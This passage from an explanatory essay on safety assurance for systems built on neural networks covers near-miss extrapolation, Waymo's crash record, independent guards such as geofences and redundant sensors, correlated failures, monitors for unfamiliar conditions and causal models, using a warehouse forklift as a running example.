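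For the forklift, engineers could measure how much of its safety margin the truck uses up each time it stops. Suppose it should stop with 100 cm to spare. In 100,000 demands, it uses more than 50 cm of that margin 100 times, and on those occasions it goes past 50 cm by 7 cm on average. A hit requires it to go past by another 50 cm. Under broad conditions, the theory gives the shape of this upper tail:

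P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the distance beyond the 50 cm threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how slowly the probability falls. When ξ is close to zero, the formula is approximately e^(−y/σ). With σ at 7 cm, the chance of a hit is then 0.001 × e^(−50/7), or about 0.8 per million demands. The engineers would have evidence that the truck meets its target after 100 days instead of 8.2 years.

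However, the estimate is sensitive to ξ. If ξ is 0.1 instead of zero and the average excess is the same, the chance of a hit is 2.9 per million, almost three times the target. A hundred near misses are too few to distinguish between these two values of ξ.

The method also assumes that near misses and collisions come from the same process. This is plausible for worn brakes, which make a truck stop a little later each week, and for a network that detects people slightly late. But the extrapolation leaves out the kind of failure that the engineers have most trouble explaining, in which version B does not detect somebody at all. The truck then does not brake, and there may have been no series of ever closer stops to warn them.

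### What Waymo's crash record supports

Waymo's robotaxis are a very large test of a system that relies on learned models. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers, based on police records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the benchmark towards the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of such crashes are not reported to the police.

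The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates, and do not include uncertainty in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
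| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not mistakes in the benchmark. Even so, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference in injury crashes. The result has changed little as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes.

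Waymo produced these figures itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would typically have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is 68 percent fewer, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent by the same calculation. The result depends on how the researchers judged each crash, but they would have had to leave out more than two thirds of the relevant crashes for Waymo's true rate to equal that of human drivers.

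In the IIHS results, Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and periods, and differences in the benchmarks may explain part of the gap.

Critics have other objections. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Some Waymo cars travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction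 in crashes that deploy airbags is just as large. IIHS adds that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on the city streets where the cars operate. It is much weaker evidence about their safety on freeways and in snow, and no evidence about other companies' cars. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

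The totals can also miss a particular danger. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anybody, so those violations don't appear in the crash statistics. The totals also provide little evidence about a single software release. The faulty release of autumn 2025 was in wide use for about nine weeks, and at two million miles a week the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles. At its usual rate, Waymo would expect 0.2 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance. If a release tripled the rate, the expected number would be 0.6, and there would still be a 55 percent chance of none.

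### Why deaths are harder to bound

Waymo does not report a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over the same 271.3 million miles. Even if no crash in those miles had killed anyone, the zero-failure bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.

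Bloomfield and Rushby say it is widely accepted that driverless cars should aim for 100 or even 1,000 times fewer deaths than human drivers cause. To support the 100-fold target by mileage alone, a fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles without a death, 100 times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and Waymo's low count is encouraging. But inferring a similar reduction in deaths requires assuming that the same share of serious crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. That share may differ because the mix of crashes is different. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Deaths will have fallen by more than injuries if the remaining crashes are less deadly than the ones Waymo avoids, and by less if they are deadlier.

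Waymo's researchers also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This gives a causal reason to expect fewer deaths, since the software does not speed or drink. But every reconstruction began with a crash that people had caused, so the study could not include fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

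## Protecting people from the errors of a learned model

Engineers may be able to stop a neural network's errors from hurting anyone even if they cannot explain those errors or test the network for eight years. They can add a guard, a separate component that checks or overrides the network and is simple enough to analyse by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. Engineers trust the learned model as little as possible and base the causal argument on the guard. The alternative is to improve the model's training data and study its errors until engineers have good reason to trust the model itself.

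### Assurance in the guard or in the model

A monitor can be simple because checking an action is usually easier than choosing one. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives the example of keeping a car in its lane. The main system has to find the lane, but a monitor only has to check that there are no obstacles and nothing is coming towards the car. The monitor also has written requirements, which a learned model lacks.

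Suppose a network fails on one demand in 1,000, and engineers are 99.9 percent confident that the guard has no faults. The chance that both fail on the same demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A guard without faults works on every demand, including those on which the network fails. The calculation assumes the worst case for a faulty guard, which is that it fails whenever the network does. Engineers therefore don't have to show that the two fail on different occasions, but the guard must be simple enough that it could plausibly have no faults. Rushby developed the theory behind this calculation with Bev Littlewood.

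Rushby also says that monitors based on the rules of safe driving would "surely have prevented" three fatal crashes, including Uber's, though that is easier to say in hindsight. A monitor that raised many false alarms would have had the same problem that led Uber's engineers to delay emergency braking. Rushby lists false alarms as a challenge for monitors and says the approach still needs research.

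Those who prefer to work on the model can point out that a guard limits the model's usefulness. If a guard stops a forklift for every object, the forklift gains little from a network that can recognise people. Their tools are also improving. Dietterich describes a method that Moss and colleagues applied to a runway detection system. Only 0.6 percent of ordinary random samples were failures, compared with 57.2 percent when the method concentrated on conditions where failures seemed likely. The method then weighted each failure by how often its conditions would occur in operation, and estimated an overall failure probability of 0.58 percent.

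Engineers learn much more about a model's weaknesses from such a search than from random tests. But a failure probability of 0.58 percent is far too high for a model that works alone, and the estimate depends on how well the engineers have described the operating conditions. The two approaches also work together. In the calculation above, making the network ten times more reliable lowers the risk as much as reducing doubt about the guard tenfold.

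### A geofence for a drone

A geofence keeps an unmanned aircraft inside permitted airspace or out of prohibited airspace. Many commercial drones have one, but it usually runs on the same processor as the autopilot and relies on satellite positioning. A single fault can therefore disable both the autopilot and the fence. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA geofence that works independently of the autopilot and has a second source of position data, a network of ground transmitters.

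Before a flight, the operator loads the limits of the airspace as polygons. These are the hard boundaries, which the drone must never cross. Safeguard then calculates two more boundaries for each polygon:

- The terminate boundary lies at a distance ε from the hard boundary, where ε is the furthest the drone could travel after an emergency measure such as cutting power to its motors.
- The warning boundary lies further away, at a distance found by multiplying ε by a factor ρ, which is greater than 1.

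When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn back. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism that cuts the power or opens a parachute, whatever the autopilot is doing.

The distances change with the drone's speed. In some of the tests, the drone flew 30 metres above the ground. An object takes about 2.5 seconds to fall that far, so without air resistance a drone flying at 8 metres a second would travel about 20 metres horizontally after losing power. At 2 metres a second, it would travel about 5 metres. With ρ set to 1.5, the faster drone would get its warning 30 metres from the hard boundary.

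Safeguard must also determine whether the drone is inside a polygon. One of its two methods draws a line outward from the drone and counts how often the line crosses the polygon's edges. An odd number means the drone is inside. Some shapes can make the count wrong, for example if the line passes exactly through a corner and the program counts the crossing twice. Young and colleagues specified and verified these functions with a theorem prover, which helped them find problematic shapes.

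In one flight test, the planned route led into a prohibited zone, and the autopilot turned the drone away three times after warnings. In another, the engineers made the autopilot ignore the warnings, as it might after a failure, and Safeguard made the drone land before it reached the zone. These few flights could not establish a low failure rate. The stronger evidence is that engineers can list what would have to go wrong: a mistake in the polygons, the position, the calculation or ε, or a failed termination mechanism. None of these depends on how the autopilot chooses its route. An operator could replace the autopilot with a neural network and keep most of the argument, as long as the drone's movements stayed within the assumptions behind ε.

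Wind makes ε uncertain, because it can carry a falling drone further than expected. Young and colleagues were considering using the worst winds in the forecast and forbidding take-off above a set wind speed. The geofence protects only against the drone leaving the permitted area. A drone that loses power inside that area can still fall on someone, so the operator needs a separate reason to believe that nobody is underneath.

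### When the guard has to find people

The guard for version B, the forklift with the camera and neural network, has to find people as they move, because their positions can't be loaded before a shift the way an operator loads the boundaries of an airfield. The warehouse could use version A's laser scanner as the guard, but then the forklift would stop for every pallet again. To keep the forklift moving past harmless objects, the guard must ignore some of what it detects, and it will sometimes ignore a person.

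Suppose the warehouse instead adds a simple radar that gives each object a score for how strongly it resembles a person. People score 5 on average and other objects score 0. Both groups vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On a day when the trucks meet 1,000 people and 10,000 other objects, the results depend on the score at which the radar stops a truck:

| Radar stops the truck above a score of | People missed per day | False stops per day |
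|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 228 |
| 3 | 23 | 13 |

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a sensor that distinguishes people from objects more clearly, or a second sensor.

Needless stops can also hurt people. A forklift that brakes hard may drop its load, and a car may be hit from behind. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain how an example in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 limits needless emergency braking. The system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles cover 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 such collisions, the limit is one needless braking per 3 million km. The limit is cautious in one respect, because not every needless braking leads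 to a collision.

When engineers combine sensors, they have to decide how many must detect a person before the vehicle stops. The figures below assume that each sensor misses one person in 1,000 and mistakes one harmless object in 100 for a person, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| The vehicle stops if a person is reported by | People missed | False stops per harmless object |
|---|---|---|
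| Either of two sensors | 1 per million | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 2,000 per million | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 per million | 0.03% |

The two-out-of-three rule gives up a little protection to avoid most false stops. The low figures in the table all depend on independence, the fourth premise of the conventional safety argument.

### Whether the camera and radar fail together

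Suppose either the camera or the radar can stop version B, and each fails once per 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. That uses up the forklift's whole target, leaving no allowance for brake or controller failures.

Now suppose the radar also fails in 5 percent of camera failures. The joint failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 per million. With 1,000 demands a day, the fleet would fail to stop about every 20 days instead of every 1,000. The radar's overall failure rate can still be one per 1,000 demands, so engineers who tested each sensor separately would see no difference between the two cases.

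Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two systems that each fail with a small probability p:

joint failure probability ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always occur together. It is different from the ρ in the geofence. With p at 0.001, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the rate of joint failure from 1 to 11 per million.

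To show that the forklift meets its target, engineers must establish that the radar also fails in at most about one in 1,000 camera failures. By the zero-failure bound, they need about 3,000 camera failures in which the radar works every time. The camera fails once per 1,000 demands, so collecting 3,000 failures takes about 3 million demands, or 8.2 years, which is as long as testing the whole truck. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same result for failure targets in general.

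A shorter test can still rule out strong dependence. If the radar works in the first 60 camera failures, which would take about two months to collect, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 5 percent of them. For a stronger claim, they need to know why the camera fails. Suppose they find these causes:

| Cause | Share of camera failures | Effect on the radar |
|---|---|---|
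| Glare or darkness | 60% | None, because the radar sends out its own radio waves |
| Clothes that match the background | 35% | Little, because the radar does not use colour |
| Steel racking hides most of the person | 5% | Blocks the radar too |

The racking alone would account for the 5 percent. The two sensors rely on different physics, which is a good reason to expect independence in the first two rows but not in the third. Engineers can address the problem in the third row, for instance by slowing trucks at the ends of racks.

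Engineers can also make the camera fail on purpose. At 100 trials a day, a team could shine a low light at the camera and move a dummy through the truck's path 3,000 times in a month. Covering the lens would be less useful, because it would test the radar in ordinary conditions rather than in the conditions that cause camera failures. Staged tests also leave out causes that nobody has thought of, so the claim that the camera and radar fail independently is only as good as the list of causes. Engineers can at least examine and extend that list.

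A second neural network would give less protection than the radar. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When two networks shared their training data, design and method of setting the starting weights, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Changing all three reduced it only to 0.58, mostly because of the separate training data. Each of the more varied networks was wrong on about 10 percent of the letters. With a correlation of 0.58, both would be wrong on about 6.5 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent if their errors were independent.

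The researchers also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. In another experiment, networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions made errors that were less correlated but still not independent. These were toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The results are good evidence against assuming that separately trained networks fail independently, but weak evidence of how often a camera and a radar would fail together.

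### BMW's two-out-of-three vote

Carmakers have a strong reason to rely on independence, because it greatly reduces the testing they need. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposed having at least two independent systems able to detect any object, partly to make each system easier to validate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used this kind of reasoning for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away.

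In BMW's simplified design, a camera, a lidar and a radar each have their own neural network, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three networks signal for one. This setup guards a separate driving system that is also designed for comfort, and it intervenes only if that system does not react enough. The design's structure therefore follows the dependability perspective, but the guard contains learned models.

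Suppose the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), so that a sensor without any misses does not count as perfect. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

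Engineers would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to get an estimate this low by testing the whole system without looking inside it. The vote reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The reduction in testing is larger for stricter targets. In another example, the car has to avoid a vehicle that partly blocks its lane, and may fail at most five times in 10 million encounters. Testing the whole system would take about 2 million trials without a failure. With three equally reliable and independent sensors, each could fail about four times in 10,000 encounters. Supporting that rate would take about 2,450 trials without a failure, which reduces the number of trials by a factor of about 800. Werling and colleagues chose their numbers to explain the method, so these factors are not measured reductions for BMW's car.

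Werling and colleagues support the independence assumption with causal reasons. The sensors work on different physical principles, the networks learn from separate datasets, and engineers check the shared development tools for errors. But they also describe causes that the sensors share. Radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background, and the example with the greatest saving involves a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. Two of the sensors therefore have a known reason to fail together in that example.

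BMW's method deals with known shared causes by measuring performance separately where they are present. Suppose each of two sensors fails on 4 percent of demands in thick dust and on 0.02 percent otherwise, and that 2 percent of demands happen in dust. Each sensor then fails about once per 1,000 demands overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives one joint failure per million, but the correct calculation treats the two conditions separately:

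0.02 × 0.04² + 0.98 × 0.0002² ≈ 32 per million

Werling and colleagues use expert discussion and planned experiments on a test track to find factors like dust. They keep even a weak factor in the model if it affects several sensors.

An unknown shared cause would be easy to miss. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that defeats two of the three sensors, the vote's failure rate rises about tenfold, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90 percent chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can reduce shared influences but not eliminate them, and that rare failures provide little data for estimating how strongly the sensors depend on each other.

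Betschinske and colleagues, whose research Continental funded, reviewed the known ways to reduce the test driving needed for automated vehicles. They found that every method had substantial weaknesses and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Redundancy can still make a car much safer, but engineers cannot claim the full reduction in testing without a good account of shared causes of failure.

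### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

Some guards monitor operating conditions rather than detect people. They slow or stop the truck when conditions are unlike those in the training data.

At the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a way to build such a check from recorded conditions without training a network. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped curve that is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. The method combines the curves αᵢ into a single measure of familiarity:

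α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

Suppose a forklift has operated at light levels of 100 and 200 lux, and each curve has a width of 50 lux. At 150 lux, each curve has a value of 0.61, so the familiarity is 0.85. At 300 lux, the familiarity is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the truck could operate normally at 150 lux but not at 300. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using separate data and a limit on how often the monitor may wrongly reject normal conditions. They excluded neural networks as monitors because a network would need its own training, safety argument and operating domain.

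Engineers can analyse this kind of monitor much as they would a geofence, but it checks only the quantities they chose to measure. If a visitor without a vest walks into a well-lit aisle, the light, speed and dust readings are all normal, so the monitor allows the truck to continue. A network that relies on vests to detect people misses the visitor.

A novelty detector can instead examine the picture itself, usually through the features that a neural network has learned. Dietterich describes a 2022 experiment that shows why this can fail. Researchers trained a network on six kinds of object and then gave it pictures of four others. Many of the new pictures ended up among the familiar ones in the network's internal representation, so no detector using this representation could tell them apart. A network learns features for its training task, and these may not distinguish new kinds of object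 from familiar ones.

Larger models trained on much more varied pictures should have more of the necessary features. Dietterich reported in 2025 that such models had brought major improvements, but he also said that no method can be guaranteed to detect everything new.

Rushby also suggests checking that a network's answers change smoothly over time. If it classifies an object as a stop sign in three pictures, a birdcage in the fourth and a stop sign again in the fifth, the fourth answer is probably wrong. This check can catch isolated errors, but version B may miss a crouching worker in every picture, and the check would not catch that error because the answers would be consistent.

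A monitor can therefore be useful but not sufficient on its own. If it catches 90 percent of the failures of a camera that fails once per 1,000 demands, 100 failures per million demands remain. To reduce the rate to one per million, it would have to catch 99.9 percent, and engineers would again need about 3,000 camera failures to show that it does.

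## Causal knowledge of the environment and of the model

A backup sensor or a monitor can protect people even when nobody knows why a network fails, but engineers would need thousands of camera failures to show that the protection is good enough. If they knew what causes the failures, they could create the dangerous conditions on purpose instead of waiting for them. Some causes are in the truck's surroundings, such as sunlight shining into the camera, and others are in the values the network calculates from each picture. Engineers study the two with different methods, and knowledge of one can't replace the other. For example, they may know exactly when the sun will reach the lens but not what the network will do with the picture.

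### Golf on the moon

*AI + Safety*, a DNV position paper (Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen, 2018), uses golf to show what records of past events leave out. Its example is a simulated tournament in which 156 players hit about 8,500 shots, not counting putts. A program trained on these shots could advise a golfer which club to use for a given distance. The program would learn that the pitching wedge, a club with a steeply angled face, gives the shortest shots, but on the moon that club gives the longest.

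The ranking reverses because the moon has almost no air. A steeply angled face launches the ball at a higher angle and with more backspin. In air, backspin produces lift, which slows the ball's forward motion. Without air, spin has no effect, and the range depends only on the launch speed v, the launch angle θ and gravity g:

range = v² × sin(2θ) ÷ g

Without air, the range is greatest at 45 degrees. If two balls leave the moon's surface at 40 metres a second, one at 11 degrees and the other at 24, they travel about 370 and 730 metres. Stronger gravity would shorten both shots by the same factor, so the steeper shot would also go further on an Earth without air. A program could study a thousand times as many shots on Earth without learning this, because they all flew through air.

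The equation doesn't show how much golfers vary in their aim or in the spin they give the ball, so Agrell and colleagues take that variation from the records and use physics to calculate the ball's flight. Detailed physical simulations can take days, which is too slow for a machine that has to act at once, so they suggest running the simulations in advance and training a fast model on the results.

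They also describe a case where engineers knew the physics and still overlooked an accident. In 1997 a Swedish magazine found that the new Mercedes A-Class could overturn at fairly low speed when it swerved as if to avoid a moose. Mercedes recalled the cars, suspended sales for three months and redesigned the chassis and suspension. A simple balance of forces gives the speed at which a vehicle starts to tip:

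v = √(g × r × b ÷ h)

Here r is the radius of the turn, b is half the distance between the left and right wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. Suppose a forklift with a b of 0.5 metres makes a turn with a radius of 1.5 metres. With a low load and an h of 0.6 metres, it tips at 3.5 metres a second. With a raised load and an h of 1.5 metres, it tips at 2.2 metres a second. If these forklifts have always turned at up to 3 metres a second with low loads, their records contain no accidents, and a model trained on the records could approve the same speed with the load raised.

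This is a strong argument for using physics wherever engineers have the equations. Agrell and colleagues limit it to problems where causal knowledge is available, at least in principle. Engineers can use physics to predict much about the forklift, including how far it travels while braking and when the sun shines into its camera. But no equation relates pixel brightness to the presence of a person, so they can't use physics to predict whether the network will recognise somebody.

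### From the training data to an unsafe action

Burton's causal model, which runs from a limit in the training data or the network's design to an unsafe action, connects the surroundings to the network. For glare in the warehouse, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Forklift example | How engineers could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the training data | Few pictures taken in low sun | Collect more of them |
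| Insufficiency in the network | Needs strong contrast between a person and the background | Retrain the network and test it at low contrast |
| Triggering condition | Low sun shines into the lens | Fit a blind |
| Wrong output | The network reports an empty aisle | Detect overexposed pictures and slow the truck |
| Later check fails to catch the error | The previous pictures also showed nobody | Add a radar |
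| Unsafe action | The truck doesn't brake | Keep people out of the aisle |

Analysts can follow the causal chain forward from an insufficiency or back from a failure found in testing. Burton distinguishes measures that developers take before the system enters service, such as collecting pictures, from those that work during operation, such as a radar. Analysts must also consider what could weaken each measure. For instance, developers may have trouble collecting pictures in low sun at the warehouse if the sun reaches the lens for only a few weeks a year.

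Burton's model is a template that engineers have to fill in. They can identify the triggering condition by studying the warehouse. The insufficiency is harder to identify, because "needs strong contrast" is a guess about how the network works internally until somebody tests it.

### Networks of correlations and networks of causes

Engineers often use a Bayesian network to work out how several conditions combine. This is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. People can read it, and despite its name, it isn't a neural network.

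The arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causes. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, consider a graph with two variables, the brightness of an object and whether a camera detects it. An arrow in either direction fits the data, since both graphs can reproduce the same joint probabilities. Only the arrow from brightness to detection correctly represents the effects of an intervention, because turning up the lights can affect detection, but changing the detector's output does not affect the lights.

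In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from causes to effects. To calculate the result of setting a variable, engineers delete the arrows that point to it, because its usual causes no longer determine it.

Gansch and colleagues then add the weather, which affects both brightness and detection. In their example, the camera misses 5.5 percent of objects, and it misses fewer of the bright ones. An engineer who saw only this correlation might add a step that brightens every picture. That would raise the miss rate to 5.66 percent, because high brightness itself makes detection worse and only appears helpful because of the weather that accompanies it. According to the causal calculation, medium brightness works best and lowers the miss rate to 5.39 percent. These differences are small and come from a constructed example.

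The same researchers compare a causal network with a fault tree for a system with two sensors. The fault tree treats each triggering condition as independent, although dense traffic makes it more likely that something hides an object. In the fault tree, the system fails only in dense traffic. The causal network also allows for imperfect links between causes and effects, and in it the failure rate in light traffic is lower by a factor of only 3.6. An engineer who relied on the fault tree might wrongly conclude that keeping the system out of dense traffic would prevent all failures. The data for this comparison don't come from a real perception system either.

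*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a more formal model of a system's surroundings. It builds on structural causal models, in which an equation calculates each variable from its direct causes and a random term. For example, the amount of glare might depend on the sun's height, the position of a blind and unpredictable cloud. The model combines these causal relations with probabilities and with constraints that a program can check. For the forklift, one constraint might be a speed limit of 1 metre a second when glare is above a set level.

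In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), Zou explains why a model that predicts well may not be enough. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer also has to know how the risk changes if visibility worsens during a drive, and whether the assumptions behind the vehicle’s safety case still hold.

This contrast applies to networks of correlations. It is smaller for the causal networks of Gansch and colleagues, which can also predict the effects of interventions. Structural equations can also be used to answer questions about a single past event, such as whether a blind would have prevented yesterday's failure. Tables of probabilities generally can't do this, just as assigning flashing beacons by lottery could not show which near misses a beacon would have prevented. But somebody has to justify the equations,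 and data alone often can't show which of several sets is right. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method by deriving hazards and safety requirements for driving, which shows how the method works but not how much it reduces risk.

### A causal graph for the forklift

Suppose the warehouse's records show that version B's camera misses more people when the sun is low. The engineers draw this graph:

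- late afternoon → low sun → glare → missed person → no stop
- late afternoon → crouching → missed person

The second line is there because workers refill the low shelves late in the day. When the sun is low, 40 percent of the people whom the truck meets are crouching, compared with 10 percent at other times. Glare occurs whenever the sun is low and at no other time. The miss rates per 10,000 demands are:

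| | Standing | Crouching |
|---|---|---|
| No glare | 2 | 20 |
| Glare | 10 | 60 |

The camera therefore misses 30 people per 10,000 demands in low sun (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60) and 3.8 at other times (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20). A manager who blamed the sun for the whole difference would expect a blind to reduce 30 misses to 3.8. But a blind removes only the glare, and the workers still crouch. Deleting the arrow from low sun to glare gives the right prediction:

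0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 misses per 10,000 demands

The blind is worth fitting, but it would leave more than twice as many misses as the manager expected.

The engineers can derive a test from the graph. If glare causes misses, a bright lamp shining into the camera at noon should have the same effect as low sun on people in the same posture. They could move a crouching dummy through the truck's path 3,000 times with the lamp on and 3,000 times with it off. From the table, they would expect about 18 misses with the lamp on and 6 with it off. If the two counts were about the same, they would have to look for another cause. They could also open and close the blind at random on different afternoons, which would test the real sun but take longer.

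They can use the same graph to design a monitor. Glare is a more direct cause of the miss than the time of day, so the monitor should measure the share of overexposed pixels and slow the truck when that share is too high. A monitor based on a clock would slow trucks on cloudy afternoons and do nothing about glare from a welding torch in the morning.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply a similar method to a self-parking car. They start with the danger of hitting a pedestrian and use a fault tree to trace it to measurable conditions, including the sun's angle, artificial light, fog, rain and speed. They combine these conditions with evidence about the training data and the model in a Bayesian network. While the car drives, the network uses current measurements to estimate how likely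 the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

The limits of safe operation need as much care as the choice of conditions. Even if an analysis starts with causes, its final limits can reflect correlation if a program learns them from data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by fitting decision trees, which are sets of learned if-then rules, to simulated drives. In one set of conditions, with heavy rain and a speed above about 57 km/h, the rules allow visibility of up to 2,615 metres but nothing clearer. There is no obvious physical reason why clearer air would make the car less safe, so the rule may reflect which drives the simulation happened to include. A reviewer can at least question such a rule, because it is readable.

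### When the graph leaves out a cause

Engineers can draw wrong conclusions from a causal graph that omits a relevant variable. Suppose a sweeping machine also runs in the late afternoon and raises dust that hides people from the camera. If the engineers leave out the dust, they will blame glare for some of the misses that dust causes and overestimate how many misses the blind will prevent.

The engineers can find some omissions by checking what the graph implies. In the graph, the time of day affects misses only through glare and posture, so the camera should miss standing people in pictures without glare equally often at noon and in the late afternoon. If it missed them more often in the afternoon with the blind closed, that would suggest the graph lacks a cause, such as dust.

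For rare failures, this check needs a lot of data. Without glare, the camera should miss about 2 standing people in 10,000 demands. If it misses 4 in 10,000 afternoon demands, the engineers can't conclude much, because chance alone would produce 4 or more misses about 14 percent of the time.

The experiment with the blind is less vulnerable to this problem. If the engineers choose at random which afternoons have the blind closed, dust will tend to affect both groups equally, so the comparison gives the blind's effect under those conditions even if nobody has thought of dust. The experiment doesn't explain the remaining misses or cover causes that were absent during the test. For example, neither the graph nor the experiment would show the risk from a glass roof at the next warehouse.

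*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection about vehicles that predict what will happen around them. When a car turns left across traffic, the most likely future may be a clear road, but whether it is safe to accelerate may depend on a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle. If the model doesn't represent that possibility, making its probabilities more accurate won't make it account for the pedestrian. Ma and colleagues want such models to expose their limits, so that the car can wait or move slowly until it can see more.

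Learning the graph from data doesn't remove the difficulty. *CausalNav* (2026) tested learned causal graphs on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Across ten training runs, the graphs recovered the true structure well above chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs with more accurate graphs did not control the cart measurably better (the correlation between accuracy and benefit was −0.15). Ten runs are too few to rule out a useful relationship, since the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. But the result is a reason to measure how much a causal model helps instead of assuming that a more accurate graph makes a system safer.

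The objection applies to conventional analysis too, since a fault tree also leaves out causes that nobody considers. Drawing a graph helps because someone who has worked in the warehouse can look at it and ask about the sweeping machine. The graph is therefore useful for choosing tests and monitors, but it is weak evidence that no other cause exists.

### Reading and changing values inside a network

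Even a complete causal graph of the warehouse would represent the neural network as a single arrow from glare and posture to a missed person. To find out what happens inside the network, researchers examine its activations, the internal values it calculates while producing an output.

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers collect examples with and without some feature, such as a vest, and record the activations h₁, h₂ and so on. They then fit a simple formula:

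score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

They choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for pictures with a vest and low for the others. If the score also separates new pictures, the activations contain information about vests.

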